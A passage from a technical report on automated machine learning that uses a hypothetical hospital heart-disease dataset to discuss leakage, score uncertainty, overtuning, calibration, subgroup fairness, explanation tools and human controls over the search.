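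Microsoft advises users of Azure Machine Learning, its cloud platform for building models, to suspect leakage when accuracy is abnormally high for the problem, such as 95% when predicting stock prices. It lists preventing leakage among the user's tasks, not the software's default protections. The advice works for blatant cases, but a leak that raises accuracy from 79% to 85% is hard to distinguish from a real improvement.

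Kapoor and Narayanan propose a model info sheet, a written form on which researchers must argue that their model is free of each type of leakage. An AutoML system could fill in the parts about splitting and preparing the data from its own records. A person would still have to fill in the part about features, because Kapoor and Narayanan say that judgement "requires domain knowledge".

### Uncertainty in the score

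A validation score would have come out differently with other patients or another division into folds. Microsoft's *Set up no-code Automated ML training for tabular data* warns that repeated runs with identical settings are likely to give different final scores. The spread between folds gives a rough estimate of this uncertainty. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, use the formula

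$$\operatorname{Var}\approx\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of folds, $s^2$ the variance of the scores across the folds, and $n_{\text{valid}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ the numbers of rows used for validation and training in each round.

Suppose P8 gets 43, 39, 42, 38 and 42 of 48 patients right in the five folds. The fold scores have a variance of 0.00163. With five folds the bracket is $1/5+1/4=0.45$, so the standard deviation of the average score is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Without the second term it would be 1.8 points. The second term is needed because any two of the five training sets share three of their four folds, so the five results aren't independent. The correction is approximate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) points out that no unbiased estimate of the variance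 of the average score exists.

The system should report the score with this uncertainty, as 85.0% ± 2.7 points. It can reduce the uncertainty without asking anyone by repeating the cross-validation with new random folds, but only to a point, because the number of patients is limited.

### The selection effect and the gap to the test score

Even without leakage, luck inflates the winning pipeline's validation score, by an amount that depends on how many pipelines the search tries. Suppose that 100 pipelines are equally good and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each score has about a 0.993 chance of being less than 0.0246 too high, so the chance that all 100 are is $0.993^{100}$, or about one half. The winner's score is therefore at least 0.0246 too high about half the time, and the average inflation is about 0.025.

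| Equally good pipelines tried | 1 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation of the winner's score | 0 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

The inflation is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, but it grows only a little when the search runs ten times longer. With the hospital's standard deviation of 2.7 points and eight pipelines, it would be 3.9 points if the errors were independent. In practice it is smaller, because all eight pipelines are scored on the same patients and their errors tend to be correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.9 points. Real differences in quality between the pipelines reduce it further.

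A test score isn't inflated in this way as long as nobody uses it to choose between pipelines. The system should therefore report the test score as the expected performance and use the validation score for ranking. In Azure, testing the recommended model on separate data is an optional feature that Microsoft still labels a preview.

The system should also measure the gap between the validation and test scores. P8 fell from 85.0% in validation to 81.0% on the 63 test patients. The test score has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and the gap has an uncertainty of about 5.6 points. The 4.0-point gap is smaller than its uncertainty, so the system need only report it. If P8 had scored 65% on the test patients, the gap would be about three times its uncertainty. The test patients might then differ from the others, or information might have crossed between the folds. The system should then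 stop and look for the cause, because more searching would fix neither problem. A small gap doesn't rule out leakage, because a leaking column raises both scores.

### Overtuning

A gap between validation and test scores doesn't by itself mean that the search chose badly. If every pipeline's validation score is 4 points too high, the ranking is still correct. Schneider and colleagues therefore measure something else, which they call overtuning. At each moment of a search one configuration is in the lead. If $\lambda^*_t$ is the leader after $t$ trials and $\text{test}$ is the error on new data, overtuning is

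$$\text{ot}_t=\text{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}),$$

or how much worse the current leader is than the best earlier one. Dividing this by the improvement from the first configuration to the best leader gives relative overtuning.

Suppose the first configuration in a search has an error of 0.22 on new patients, a later leader has an error of 0.18, and the final configuration has an error of 0.19. The overtuning is 0.01 and the relative overtuning is $0.01/0.04$, or 25%, so the search lost a quarter of what it had gained. If the final error were 0.23, relative overtuning would be 125%, and the hospital would have done better to keep the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call anything above 100% severe.

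A reanalysis of seven large collections of earlier searches found no overtuning in about 60% of the runs. Overtuning was below a tenth of the gain in 70% of runs, including those with none, and severe in 10%. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in over half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15%.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which the search improved the test score by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small gain gives unstable results. The severe cases therefore make up only about 6% of all runs. But the excluded runs include any in which the first configuration was the best and the search moved away from it, so the total share of harmful searches may be higher.

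Schneider and colleagues also analysed 14,400 searches of 500 trials each on tables of 500 to 5,000 rows. Their coefficients imply that using 5,000 rows instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by 47%. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by 38% compared with a single validation set. The odds were five times as high for one kind of boosted trees as for a simple linear model. Longer searches raised the odds, but only up to about three quarters of the budget. The hospital has 240 patients, fewer than the number of rows in any of these tables, and it uses boosted trees, so a long search there would be risky.

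A live system can't use overtuning to trigger a deferral, because measuring it requires the test score of every model that has led the search. If the system then went back to the model with the best test score, it would reintroduce the selection effect. An earlier study that Schneider and colleagues cite found that setting aside a second dataset for the final choice made models worse, because it left less data for the search. The practical fix is repeated cross-validation, especially for small tables. The system can also report few rows, a flexible algorithm and a single validation set as risk factors.

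### Whether more searching would help

Makarova and colleagues use the uncertainty in the score to decide when to end a search. Let $\hat r$ be the difference in validation loss between the current leader and the best configuration in the whole search space, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between any configuration's validation loss and its loss on new data. They prove that the leader's loss on new data is at most $2\epsilon+\hat r$ above the best possible. More searching can reduce $\hat r$ but not $\epsilon$. Once $\hat r$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, most of the possible shortfall comes from noise in the validation scores.

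Neither quantity is known, so the method estimates both. The statistical model that guides the search gives a plausible range of losses for each configuration. The largest improvement still plausible is the highest plausible loss of the best configuration tried minus the lowest plausible loss anywhere in the search space. The search stops when this difference is less than the standard deviation of the best configuration's cross-validated score. If P8's highest plausible loss is 0.16 and the lowest for any configuration is 0.14, the remaining improvement is at most 0.02. This is less than the standard deviation of 0.027, so the hospital's search should end.

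Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 small datasets, with up to 200 trials per search. The table compares the rule with stopping after a fixed number of trials without improvement. In each cell, the first figure is for boosted trees and the second is for random forests, which average the predictions of many separately trained trees.

| Stopping rule | Time saved | Relative rise in test error |
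|---|---|---|
| 10 trials without improvement | 84% / 84% | 5.1% / 3.1% |
| 50 trials without improvement | 50% / 50% | 2.1% / 1.5% |
| Makarova and colleagues | 14% / 32% | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| The same with a looser threshold | 22% / 58% | 0.6% / 1.3% |

The rule is cautious, so it saves less time but loses almost no accuracy. Makarova and colleagues also present it as a protection against overfitting, but it slightly raised the test error on average, so any protection appears only in some searches. When Schneider and colleagues checked the rule on other data, it reduced overtuning only a little. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (October 2026) continues the work on stopping rules.

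A system can apply such a rule on its own and needs a person only if the search ends with a model that isn't good enough. It should then report that more computing time is unlikely to help and ask whether the hospital can supply records from more patients, or better columns.

### Simple baselines and near-ties

A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. One baseline predicts the most common class for everyone. If 130 of the hospital's 240 patients are healthy, this baseline gets 54% right. For a disease that affects one patient in fifty, it would get 98% right without finding any cases. A stricter baseline is a simple model with default settings, such as P1, which got 195 patients right, compared with 204 for P8.

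Researchers believed that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the papers that claimed this and found leakage in all of them. Some had filled gaps in the training and test data together, and one had used stand-ins for the outcome as predictors. After correction, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. A comparison with a baseline is therefore reliable only after the leakage checks. Searches also often add almost nothing, as 38.5% of them gained less than 0.001 over the first configuration.

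To judge a difference between two models, the system should count the patients on whom they disagree. Suppose P8 is right and P1 wrong for 25 patients, and the reverse holds for 16. If the models were equally good, each of the 41 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and the difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{41}$, or 6.4 patients. P8's lead of 9 is 1.4 times that, which is suggestive but not convincing, particularly since the search picked P8 as the best of eight. The system should report this uncertainty and offer P1 as an alternative. If the best model can't beat the most-common-class baseline, the system should stop, because the columns may contain nothing that helps predict the outcome.

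The same count can be used to compare P8 and P4. If P8 alone is right for 18 patients and P4 alone for 16, P8's lead of 2 is well within the standard deviation of 5.8. The two are tied on accuracy, but they give different predictions for 34 patients, or 14% of the total, and P4 misses fewer people who are ill. The system should therefore show both models and ask the hospital which kind of error it would rather avoid. If two tied models gave the same prediction for nearly everyone, the system could pick the simpler one and report the tie without deferring.

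### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. Of the patients to whom it gives a 70% probability of heart disease, about 70% should turn out to be ill. To check this, the system groups patients by predicted probability, using only predictions for patients who were not in the training folds, and compares each group's average prediction with the share who were ill. P8's 240 predictions might look like this:

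| Average predicted probability | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 38 | 12 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 22 | 16 | 0.73 |
| 0.97 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 |

The average difference between prediction and outcome, weighted by group size, is about 0.06. Nearly all of it comes from the first and last groups, where P8's predictions are too extreme. Its accuracy is still 85%, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls.

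The error matters when the finished model is used to decide which patients to refer. Under Chow's rule, the hospital's software refers a patient unless one outcome has a probability above 0.92. P8 gives one outcome a probability of 0.97 for each of the 180 patients in the first and last groups, so the software refers none of them. Its predictions are wrong for one in ten of these patients, so predicting costs an average of 10 per patient, compared with 8 for a cardiologist's review.

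The system can correct overconfident probabilities, for example by lowering 0.97 to 0.90, using data from patients held out of training. With 80 patients in a group, the observed share of 0.90 has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so small datasets allow only a rough correction. The system should report the calibration table along with the correction. It needs to ask a person only if decisions will depend on the probabilities and there is too little data to correct them.

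### Results by subgroup

An average can hide a group that the model serves badly. Suppose that 160 of the 240 patients are men and 80 are women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 160 | 80 |
| Correct predictions | 142 (89%) | 62 (78%) |
| Ill patients | 85 | 25 |
| Ill patients missed | 12 (14%) | 10 (40%) |
| Healthy patients with a false alarm | 6 of 75 (8%) | 8 of 55 (15%) |

P8 is 85% accurate overall, but it misses two in five women with heart disease. The figure for women comes from only 25 patients and has a standard deviation of about 10 points, but the difference between women and men is about 2.5 times its own uncertainty. The selection effect also applies in reverse when many groups are checked. If a model served 20 groups equally well, the worst would still look about 1.9 standard deviations below average by chance. The system should therefore show the number of patients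 in each group and give most weight to groups named in advance.

Few tools do this well. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan (not Kapoor's co-author) tested eight AutoML tools on hiring data for a doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025). Only a few showed fairness alerts, and very few had dashboards that compared results between groups. The four code libraries offered especially little, so their users often had to program the comparison themselves. Azure has a dashboard that looks for groups of cases with high error rates, but it covers only the model the system recommends.

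The software should ask a person about a large difference between groups because it can't determine which remedy is acceptable. The hospital might collect data on more women, use a different threshold for them, or limit the model to men. Each choice has medical and legal consequences that aren't recorded in the table.

### Azure's data guardrails

Azure's automated machine learning, a commercial product, runs a set of checks called data guardrails and gives each result one of three states. According to Microsoft, "passed" means the software found no problem, "done" means it changed the data and the user should review the change, and "alerted" means it found a problem it couldn't fix. The full list of checks is in the documentation for an older programming interface, whose support was due to end in June 2026. A newer training page, Microsoft's *Evaluate and compare models*, lists the same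 three states and names three checks for classification: missing values, unbalanced classes and columns with very many distinct values.

The check for unbalanced classes can end in any of the three states. It detects an imbalance when the smallest class has at most 20% as many rows as the largest. The software then tests on a sample of the data whether giving the rarer class more weight improves the results, and applies the weights if it does. The hospital, with 110 ill and 130 healthy patients, would pass.

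Of the 11 checks in the older documentation, only this one can result in "alerted". The others pass, make a repair or record a setting, such as the ten cross-validation folds that Azure would choose for a table of 303 patients. Microsoft doesn't describe any state in which the run waits for an answer. None of the checks tests for leakage, calibration or differences between groups.

An automatic repair can also hide evidence of leakage. Suppose most of the blanks in the medication code belong to healthy patients, because staff enter the code after a diagnosis. Azure fills gaps in a column of categories with the most frequent value, so it would give these patients the most common code and report "done". Anyone who looked only at the repaired table would miss the pattern of blanks, which was the best sign of leakage. In a forecasting example in the same documentation, the software also adds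 a column that marks which values it filled in. A similar column for the medication code would pass much of the leaked information to the model. Dataiku's default rules wouldn't catch the medication code by its blanks either, because they reject a column for missing values only when at least 95% are missing.

A better version of this check would compare the share of blanks among ill and healthy patients before filling any in. If 10% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones have no code, the state should be "alerted", with a question about when staff enter the code.

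### Questions that no score can answer

The measurements so far all depend on the target column being correct, so none of them can detect a target that records doctors' suspicions at admission. Ten of the papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's survey raised problems with data quality, including outcomes that were poor proxies for what the researchers wanted to study. An AutoML system should ask what a 1 in the target column means and who enters it, even if all its checks pass.

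The same goes for whether a feature will be available when the hospital uses the model, which can't be determined from the data alone. In Kapoor and Narayanan's example, the feature is the use of blood-pressure drugs. When a doctor sees a new patient, no drugs have yet been prescribed for high blood pressure. By a follow-up visit the drugs are on record, but so is the diagnosis, so predicting it is trivial. Whether the column is legitimate depends on when and why someone will run the model, which the table doesn't record. The cost rule favours asking here, since a mistake can make the whole model useless and the answer may take a sentence.

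Trade-offs between accuracy and fairness are harder, because people may disagree even when they know all the facts. Lowering the threshold for women might find 6 of the 10 ill women whom P8 misses but cause 9 more false alarms, so the model would get 201 patients right instead of 204. A system could optimise a fairness metric alongside accuracy in its search, but *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) objects that existing methods often assume this is enough to produce fair outcomes, when "reality is much more complex". It sees a role for AutoML in which experts in a field still specify what they want to achieve and the software handles the method.

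Fairness metrics can also conflict. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, among both men and women. It satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. But if 53% of the men and 31% of the women are ill, it flags 47% of the men and 32% of the women, which violates demographic parity, the requirement to flag an equal share of each group. Of those flagged, 90% of the men and 78% of the women are ill, so a positive result is more likely to be correct for a man. Narayanan notes that no model can satisfy all these metrics when the outcome is more common in one group than another.

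An AutoML system can calculate each metric but has no basis for choosing between them. It can instead show the hospital two versions of P8, one with 204 correct predictions and 10 missed women and the other with 201 correct predictions and 4 missed women, and ask which to use.

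## Showing how the search reached its models

The hospital has to see how two versions of P8 differ to choose between them, but a leaderboard shows little more than a rank, a score and the name of an algorithm. *XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) describes AutoML as a black box that creates another black box. It sorts what a system could reveal into insights about the data, the process and the model. Each kind lets a person answer a different question.

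| Kind of transparency | What the system shows | Question a person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The columns, their meaning and the rows after each step of the pipeline | Did the model learn from the right information? |
| Process | The search space, the pipelines tried and how the search picked them | Did the search look widely and long enough? |
| Model | Errors, important columns and reasons for single predictions | Does this model behave sensibly enough to use? |

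A complete record of the search process wouldn't expose the leak in the hospital's medication code, because the search worked correctly on a bad column. A view of the data would show that most of the blanks in that column belong to healthy patients, and a view of the model would show that the column is among the most important. The hospital couldn't tell from either view whether there was a better pipeline that the search hadn't tried.

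### What 36 people asked for

Earlier studies, such as one by Drozdal and colleagues, asked only data scientists what they wanted to see. Zöller and colleagues interviewed 16 data scientists, 11 domain experts (such as doctors, who know their subject but often not machine learning) and 9 AutoML researchers. Each person ranked 24 cards, such as "View performance metrics", by how important the information was for establishing trust. The table gives the average rank of six of the cards, where 1 is the most important.

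| Information | Domain experts | Data scientists | AutoML researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Meaning of the input columns | 7.9 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Explanations of single predictions | 9.5 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| The complete pipeline | 16.2 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| How the search chooses pipelines | 17.5 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| The model's hyperparameters | 17.7 | 13.8 | 9.4 |

Domain experts said they lacked the background to interpret algorithm names, so seeing them wouldn't help. Data scientists said they always explore the data themselves before building a model, so they didn't need an AutoML tool to show it. Seven people added their own cards, and five of them wanted to change a pipeline and see how that affected its performance.

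The groups differed significantly on only eight of the 24 cards, and many participants found it hard to place themselves in a single role. Zöller and colleagues therefore decided against a separate display for each group.

The ranking measures what people believe would make them trust a system, which may not be what helps them catch a bad model. Data scientists ranked the meaning of the columns near the bottom, but that is what would lead them to ask at what point staff enter the medication code.

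### From algorithms down to single settings

A search can produce hundreds of models, too many to compare one by one. *ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) divides the display into three levels, all of which update while the search runs. The top level shows a histogram of scores for each algorithm. The middle level shows the variants of a chosen algorithm, such as trees that use different criteria for splitting. The lowest level plots the score against each numerical hyperparameter, and a curve underneath shows how often the search tried each value.

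One expert used the tool on the records of 559 women, some of whom had bladder cancer. The ten best of 250 models had nearly identical scores, from 0.936 to 0.939, and came from four algorithms. The expert chose nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar patients, because the histogram showed that most of its versions scored well. At the tool's lowest level, he saw that the poor versions mostly used very few neighbours. He could not have seen either pattern in a leaderboard of the ten best models.

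A second expert noticed that, in 150 trials, the search had tried a promising kind of randomised trees only three times. He limited the search to these trees and later narrowed the range of one hyperparameter, which raised the best score from 0.887 to 0.922. None of 20 unattended searches reached 0.92, although each tried more models. This result comes from one expert working on one artificial dataset. The figures are also validation scores, which a search guided by hand can inflate just as an automatic one can.

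The display also helped the experts find out why the search had rarely tried some algorithms. The search treated every variant of an algorithm as a separate candidate, so algorithms with few variants got few trials.

In a further test, all 13 graduate students clicked on the top level, ten on the middle level and seven on the lowest. The students answered 99 of 104 factual questions correctly, and four of the five they missed were about the lowest level.

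*AutoAIViz* (Weidele, Weisz and colleagues, 2020) instead shows all the pipelines in one chart, called conditional parallel coordinates. Each step of the pipeline and each result has a vertical axis, and each pipeline is a line that crosses every axis at that pipeline's value. P8's line would pass through "new features", "boosted trees" and 85.0%. Clicking on "boosted trees" adds axes for tree depth and other hyperparameters that exist only for that algorithm.

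Ten professional data scientists tried the display for 10 to 15 minutes with hardly any explanation. They answered 149 of 170 questions correctly, though up to four of the ten struggled with questions about hyperparameters. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Their average trust rating rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but with only ten participants, that change could be due to chance.

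The participants also had to pick the pipeline they thought was best. The display included each pipeline's prediction time and its group disparity, a measure of how unequally it treats different groups. Four people kept the pipeline at the top of the leaderboard. Five chose a slightly less accurate one that had about half the disparity and was twice as fast. The tenth chose a pipeline with no disparity, but its accuracy measure of 0.5 was no better than chance. A model that gives everyone the same prediction also has no disparity, so a system should always show disparity next to accuracy.

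### A flat line where the search hardly looked

A partial-dependence plot shows how the loss changes with one hyperparameter, averaged over the others. For tree depth $d$, the plotted value is

$$\hat c(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat m\left(d,\lambda^{(i)}\right),$$

where $\lambda^{(1)},\dots,\lambda^{(n)}$ are random settings of the other hyperparameters and $\hat m$ is the loss predicted by the statistical model that guides the search. Plotting it needs no further training, because the statistical model already exists.

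Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* that the plot weights all regions equally, even though an efficient search concentrates on promising regions and its statistical model is therefore unreliable elsewhere. To show this uncertainty, they draw a band around the curve. In their simpler version, they average the model's variance over the same $n$ settings and take the square root to get a standard deviation. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side.

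Suppose the hospital runs a longer search over 200 configurations of boosted trees, with depths from 1 to 12. The plot has a low point at depth 4 and is flat from depth 9 onwards.

| Tree depth | Configurations tried | Average predicted loss | Standard deviation | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 0.160 | 0.004 | 0.152 to 0.168 |
| 9 to 12 | 3 | 0.170 | 0.030 | 0.111 to 0.229 |

The viewer can conclude that the search has hardly tested deep trees. The band there includes much lower and much higher losses, so the viewer can't tell whether depth stops mattering after 9 or whether deep trees are worse than trees of depth 4. The flat shape may itself come from the lack of data. A Gaussian process, a common type of statistical model, returns to its overall average where it has no results nearby, which produces a flat line whatever the true effect is.

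The three trials are weak evidence against deep trees. The search probably avoided deep trees because the statistical model predicted little improvement from them, but that prediction rests on the same limited data. The system can settle this without asking anyone by testing ten more configurations with depths from 9 to 12, which takes 50 short training rounds on the hospital's five folds.

Even a flat line with a narrow band wouldn't prove that depth is irrelevant. Suppose that going from depth 9 to depth 12 lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.14 when the learning rate is low, and raises it from 0.14 to 0.20 when the learning rate is high. If half the settings have a low rate, the average loss is 0.17 at both depths, even though the right combination would beat P8. Drawing a separate curve for each setting of the other hyperparameters reveals these opposite effects.

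In one search over neural networks, Moosbauer and colleagues also found that the plotted loss rose with the maximum number of units in the network, while the true average loss fell. The wide band was a sign that the curve might be wrong, but it couldn't show whether the true loss rose or fell.

Their remedy is to divide the search space into regions within which the statistical model's uncertainty is similar, and to draw a separate plot for the region around the best configuration. On 35 datasets, six such divisions narrowed the bands by an average of 31% to 52%, depending on the hyperparameter. A measure of how well the curve and band together fit the truth improved by only 12% to 25%, with wide variation between datasets, so a narrower band is not always more accurate.

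### Dividing the credit among hyperparameters

Tuning raised the boosted trees' correct predictions from 192 (P5) to 201 (P6), and a data scientist may want to know which hyperparameters were responsible. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to answer this, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who contributed to it.

Suppose tuning the learning rate alone gives 7 more correct predictions, tuning tree depth alone gives 6, and tuning both gives 9. The learning rate adds 7 if it is tuned first and 3 if it is tuned after depth, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Depth adds 6 if tuned first and 2 if tuned second, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the full gain of 9. The joint gain is 4 less than the sum of the separate gains, so the benefits of tuning the two hyperparameters partly overlap.

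Wever and colleagues distinguish two uses of this calculation. An ablation shows which differences between the configuration the search found and the default settings produced the gain. A tunability analysis shows how much the search could have gained by tuning only some of the hyperparameters. In one test with a language model, the ablation attributed most of the gain to the learning rate, but the tunability analysis showed that the learning rate and another hyperparameter, momentum, were equally important and largely interchangeable. Someone who saw only the ablation might wrongly conclude that momentum isn't worth tuning.

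An older method, which XAutoML uses, rates a hyperparameter by how much the score varies when its value changes. A hyperparameter can get a high rating even if its default is already the best value, because other values make the model much worse. The tunability analysis would rate that hyperparameter at zero, which is more useful to someone deciding what to tune. Wever and colleagues also ran searches limited to the two hyperparameters that each method rated highest, and the searches based on tunability found better models.

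Ten hyperparameters have 1,024 possible subsets and each would need its own search, so the method has to estimate most of these results from a statistical model. If that model is built from an earlier search, the Shapley values will be unreliable in the same thinly sampled regions as the plots. HyperSHAP also doesn't yet cover the choice of algorithm or complete pipelines, so it can explain the difference between P5 and P6 but not between P8 and P4.

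### Code that a person can run

A system can also export a pipeline as readable code. P8's code would show how it fills the blanks in the medication code column, which new features it computes and which hyperparameters it uses. A data scientist could delete that column, rerun the code and see how far the score falls. Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot exports the models it tried as notebooks, which combine code, results and text. XAutoML can export a model, or the data after any step, to a notebook.

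When Zöller and colleagues tested XAutoML, some participants inspected the data between steps and found that some steps had no effect or weren't needed. All but one of the participants who could program praised the export function, and those who couldn't program ignored it.

The winning pipeline's code doesn't fully explain how the search reached it, because it leaves out the rejected pipelines and the reasons for rejecting them. Model-building agents can also write far more code than a reviewer can check, as NVIDIA's competition agents did. Along with its code, such an agent should keep a log with one line per experiment, stating what it changed, what score it got and whether it kept the change.

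An agent can also summarise its work in a chat. Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, reviewed 86 papers from two decades of work on visual tools that share analysis between people and software. They leave open whether newer, conversational tools improve on them or are only a potentially problematic alternative. A summary can be wrong about what the agent did, so a reviewer needs the log and the code to check it.

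### How well XAutoML worked

XAutoML combines most of these displays after a search finishes. The user starts from a leaderboard and can open any pipeline to see its errors, its most important columns and the data after each step. A replay shows how the search built its pipelines, and a map places similar pipelines close together. Scattered points on the map suggest that the search is still exploring, while stable clusters suggest that searching longer would help little.

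XAutoML explains a model as a whole by training a small decision tree to imitate the model's predictions. The user sets the size of the tree and sees how closely it matches the model. If a tree with three end points agreed with P8 on 216 of 240 patients, it would reproduce 90% of P8's predictions. If the tree's first test were whether the medication code is blank, a doctor could spot the leak without knowing anything about boosted trees.

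Zöller and colleagues tested the tool on the 36 people from the card study. The participants first saw a notebook with typical AutoML output: a text description of the best pipeline, its test loss and a plot of the search's progress. They then used XAutoML to work through at least 16 small tasks and got 96% of them right. After each part, they rated their agreement with the same statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

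| Statement | After the notebook | After XAutoML |
|---|---|---|
| I understand what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
| I have enough information to decide whether to use it | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| I have an idea of what happened during the search | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| I would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

Understanding of the search rose by 1.3 points among people with machine-learning expertise but by only 0.5 among those with domain expertise, some of whom said they had no interest in it.

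All participants saw the notebook first, and Zöller and colleagues concede that simpler plots might have produced similar gains. The study also didn't compare reactions to sound and flawed models, so it can't show whether the added trust was deserved. After seeing the decision tree and the metrics, most domain experts rejected AutoML's recommended model. Zöller and colleagues count this as catching invalid models but don't report independently checking that the models were bad.

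An explanation can also lead someone to reject a good model. In a scenario Zöller and colleagues invented to illustrate the tool, a physician rejects the best model for heart risk because the patient's sex is its second most important column. Heart disease is more common among men in the hospital's data, so a good model might well use that column.

The evidence that XAutoML helps developers is firmer. One AutoML researcher loaded a search system into it and noticed in under two minutes that the system favoured very short pipelines towards the end of a run. He later found the bug in the system's code that caused this.

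### How much to put on the screen

Users of XAutoML said they would rather have too much information than too little, since each person could pick out what they needed. But many also felt overwhelmed, and usually needed about 40 minutes to get over it. Some users of AutoAIViz found its display crowded. Practitioners interviewed by Crisan and Fiore-Gartland objected more broadly that visualisation slows the work for little gain.

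The objection applies most strongly to displays of the search process. Most participants with machine-learning expertise in the XAutoML study saw AutoML as a way to get a first model that they would improve by hand, and had no interest in refining the search space. A data scientist who tunes models every week may recover the 40 minutes, but a doctor who has to approve one model probably won't. Displays of the data and the model are more useful to the doctor, because they bear directly on whether to use the model.

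None of the studies of ATMSeer, AutoAIViz and XAutoML compared different first screens, so the following division is a judgement from the evidence.

| On the first screen | After a click |
|---|---|
| Test score with its uncertainty, next to a simple baseline | Scores of all pipelines, grouped by algorithm |
| Models tied with the best, with each type of error and the results by subgroup | A small tree that imitates the model, with its rate of agreement, and reasons for single predictions |
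| Warnings from the data checks and questions that need an answer | The data after each step |
| The most important columns and what they mean | Hyperparameter plots with uncertainty bands and the number of trials |
| One line on the search: models tried, algorithms covered and why it stopped | Code for each pipeline and the full log |

Warnings belong on the first screen because many people never open the details. Six of the 13 students who used ATMSeer never clicked on its lowest level, so they would have missed any warning there. The hospital's first screen should therefore show the warning about blanks in the medication code and the question it raises.

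## Controls for steering, overruling and stopping the search

A data scientist who reads the warning about the medication code needs a way to act on it. Before the search, they could have excluded the column. They can still pause the search while it runs, or reject P8 once it has finished. The table lists the main controls in the order they become available.

| When | Control | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
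|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Exclude a column | A known leak | The same information in other columns |
| Before | Set a constraint, such as a maximum prediction time | Models too slow to use | A limit that is itself a mistake |
| Before | Change the search space | Missing or unsuitable algorithms | Faults in the data |
| Before | Change the metric | Errors with the wrong weights | A target that records the wrong thing |
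| Before | Set the budget | Runaway costs | A search space with no good model in it |
| During | Pause | Nothing, but it prevents further waste | The cause of the problem |
| During | Redirect the search | Neglect of a promising region | A wrong metric |
| During | Remove a branch | Time lost on a hopeless algorithm | The loss of a good one removed too early |
| After | Choose another model | A poor trade-off between errors | A fault that all the models share |
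| After | Edit the code | A bad step in one pipeline | Earlier choices that relied on that step |
| After | Reject every model | Harm from using a bad one | The lack of a good one |
| After | Roll back to the old model | Future predictions | Decisions people have already made |

Excluding a column works best on the raw table, before the system computes new features. If the data scientist drops the medication code afterwards, a feature that combines it with age still carries the leak. Excluding the column after the pipelines are built also takes more work. All eight pipelines use the medication code, so switching from P8 to P4 doesn't help. The data scientist can remove the column in P8's source code, but a pipeline further down the leaderboard may then perform better than P8. Checking this takes another 40 short training rounds.

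Changing the metric takes less computation, even halfway through a search, if the system has saved every pipeline's predictions. For example, it can count each missed patient twice, which puts P4 ahead of P8, without retraining any pipelines. But the search has so far concentrated on settings that looked promising for accuracy, so it should continue for a while under the new metric.

People can also steer a running search one trial at a time. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a loop in which the software proposes several candidates when it needs human input, and an expert picks one or rejects them all and suggests another. The method in *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation* lets an expert change the current recommendation or mark regions of the search space as good or bad.

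A rollback has the narrowest effect because it doesn't correct predictions already made. Suppose P8 has scored 120 patients before the hospital returns to its old model. If P8 missed ill patients at the same rate as in validation, it wrongly classified about 11 of the 120 as healthy. The hospital has to find and recall those patients, so it needs a record of which model scored each patient.

Existing products often lack such records and controls. Narayanan found that most of the eight AutoML tools in the audit didn't let users override fairness decisions or adjust fairness settings in a meaningful way, and that the tools often kept no record of fairness-related actions.

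### How a search can take advice

Auto-WEKA searches using a form of Bayesian optimisation. An acquisition function, most commonly expected improvement, rates each untried configuration based on its predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. The search tries the highest-rated one next.

This procedure ignores what the data scientist already knows, such as which tree depths tend to work on small tables. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, see this as one reason why researchers avoid it. They cite a survey of papers from two machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, in which most tuning was manual and Bayesian optimisation accounted for less than 7%. Their method asks the user for a belief $\pi(x)$, the probability that configuration $x$ is the best one, and picks trial $n$ by

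$$x_n=\underset{x}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ a(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n},$$

where $a(x)$ is the acquisition value and $\beta$ reflects the user's confidence in the belief. The exponent shrinks as trials accumulate. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so the belief eventually makes almost no difference.

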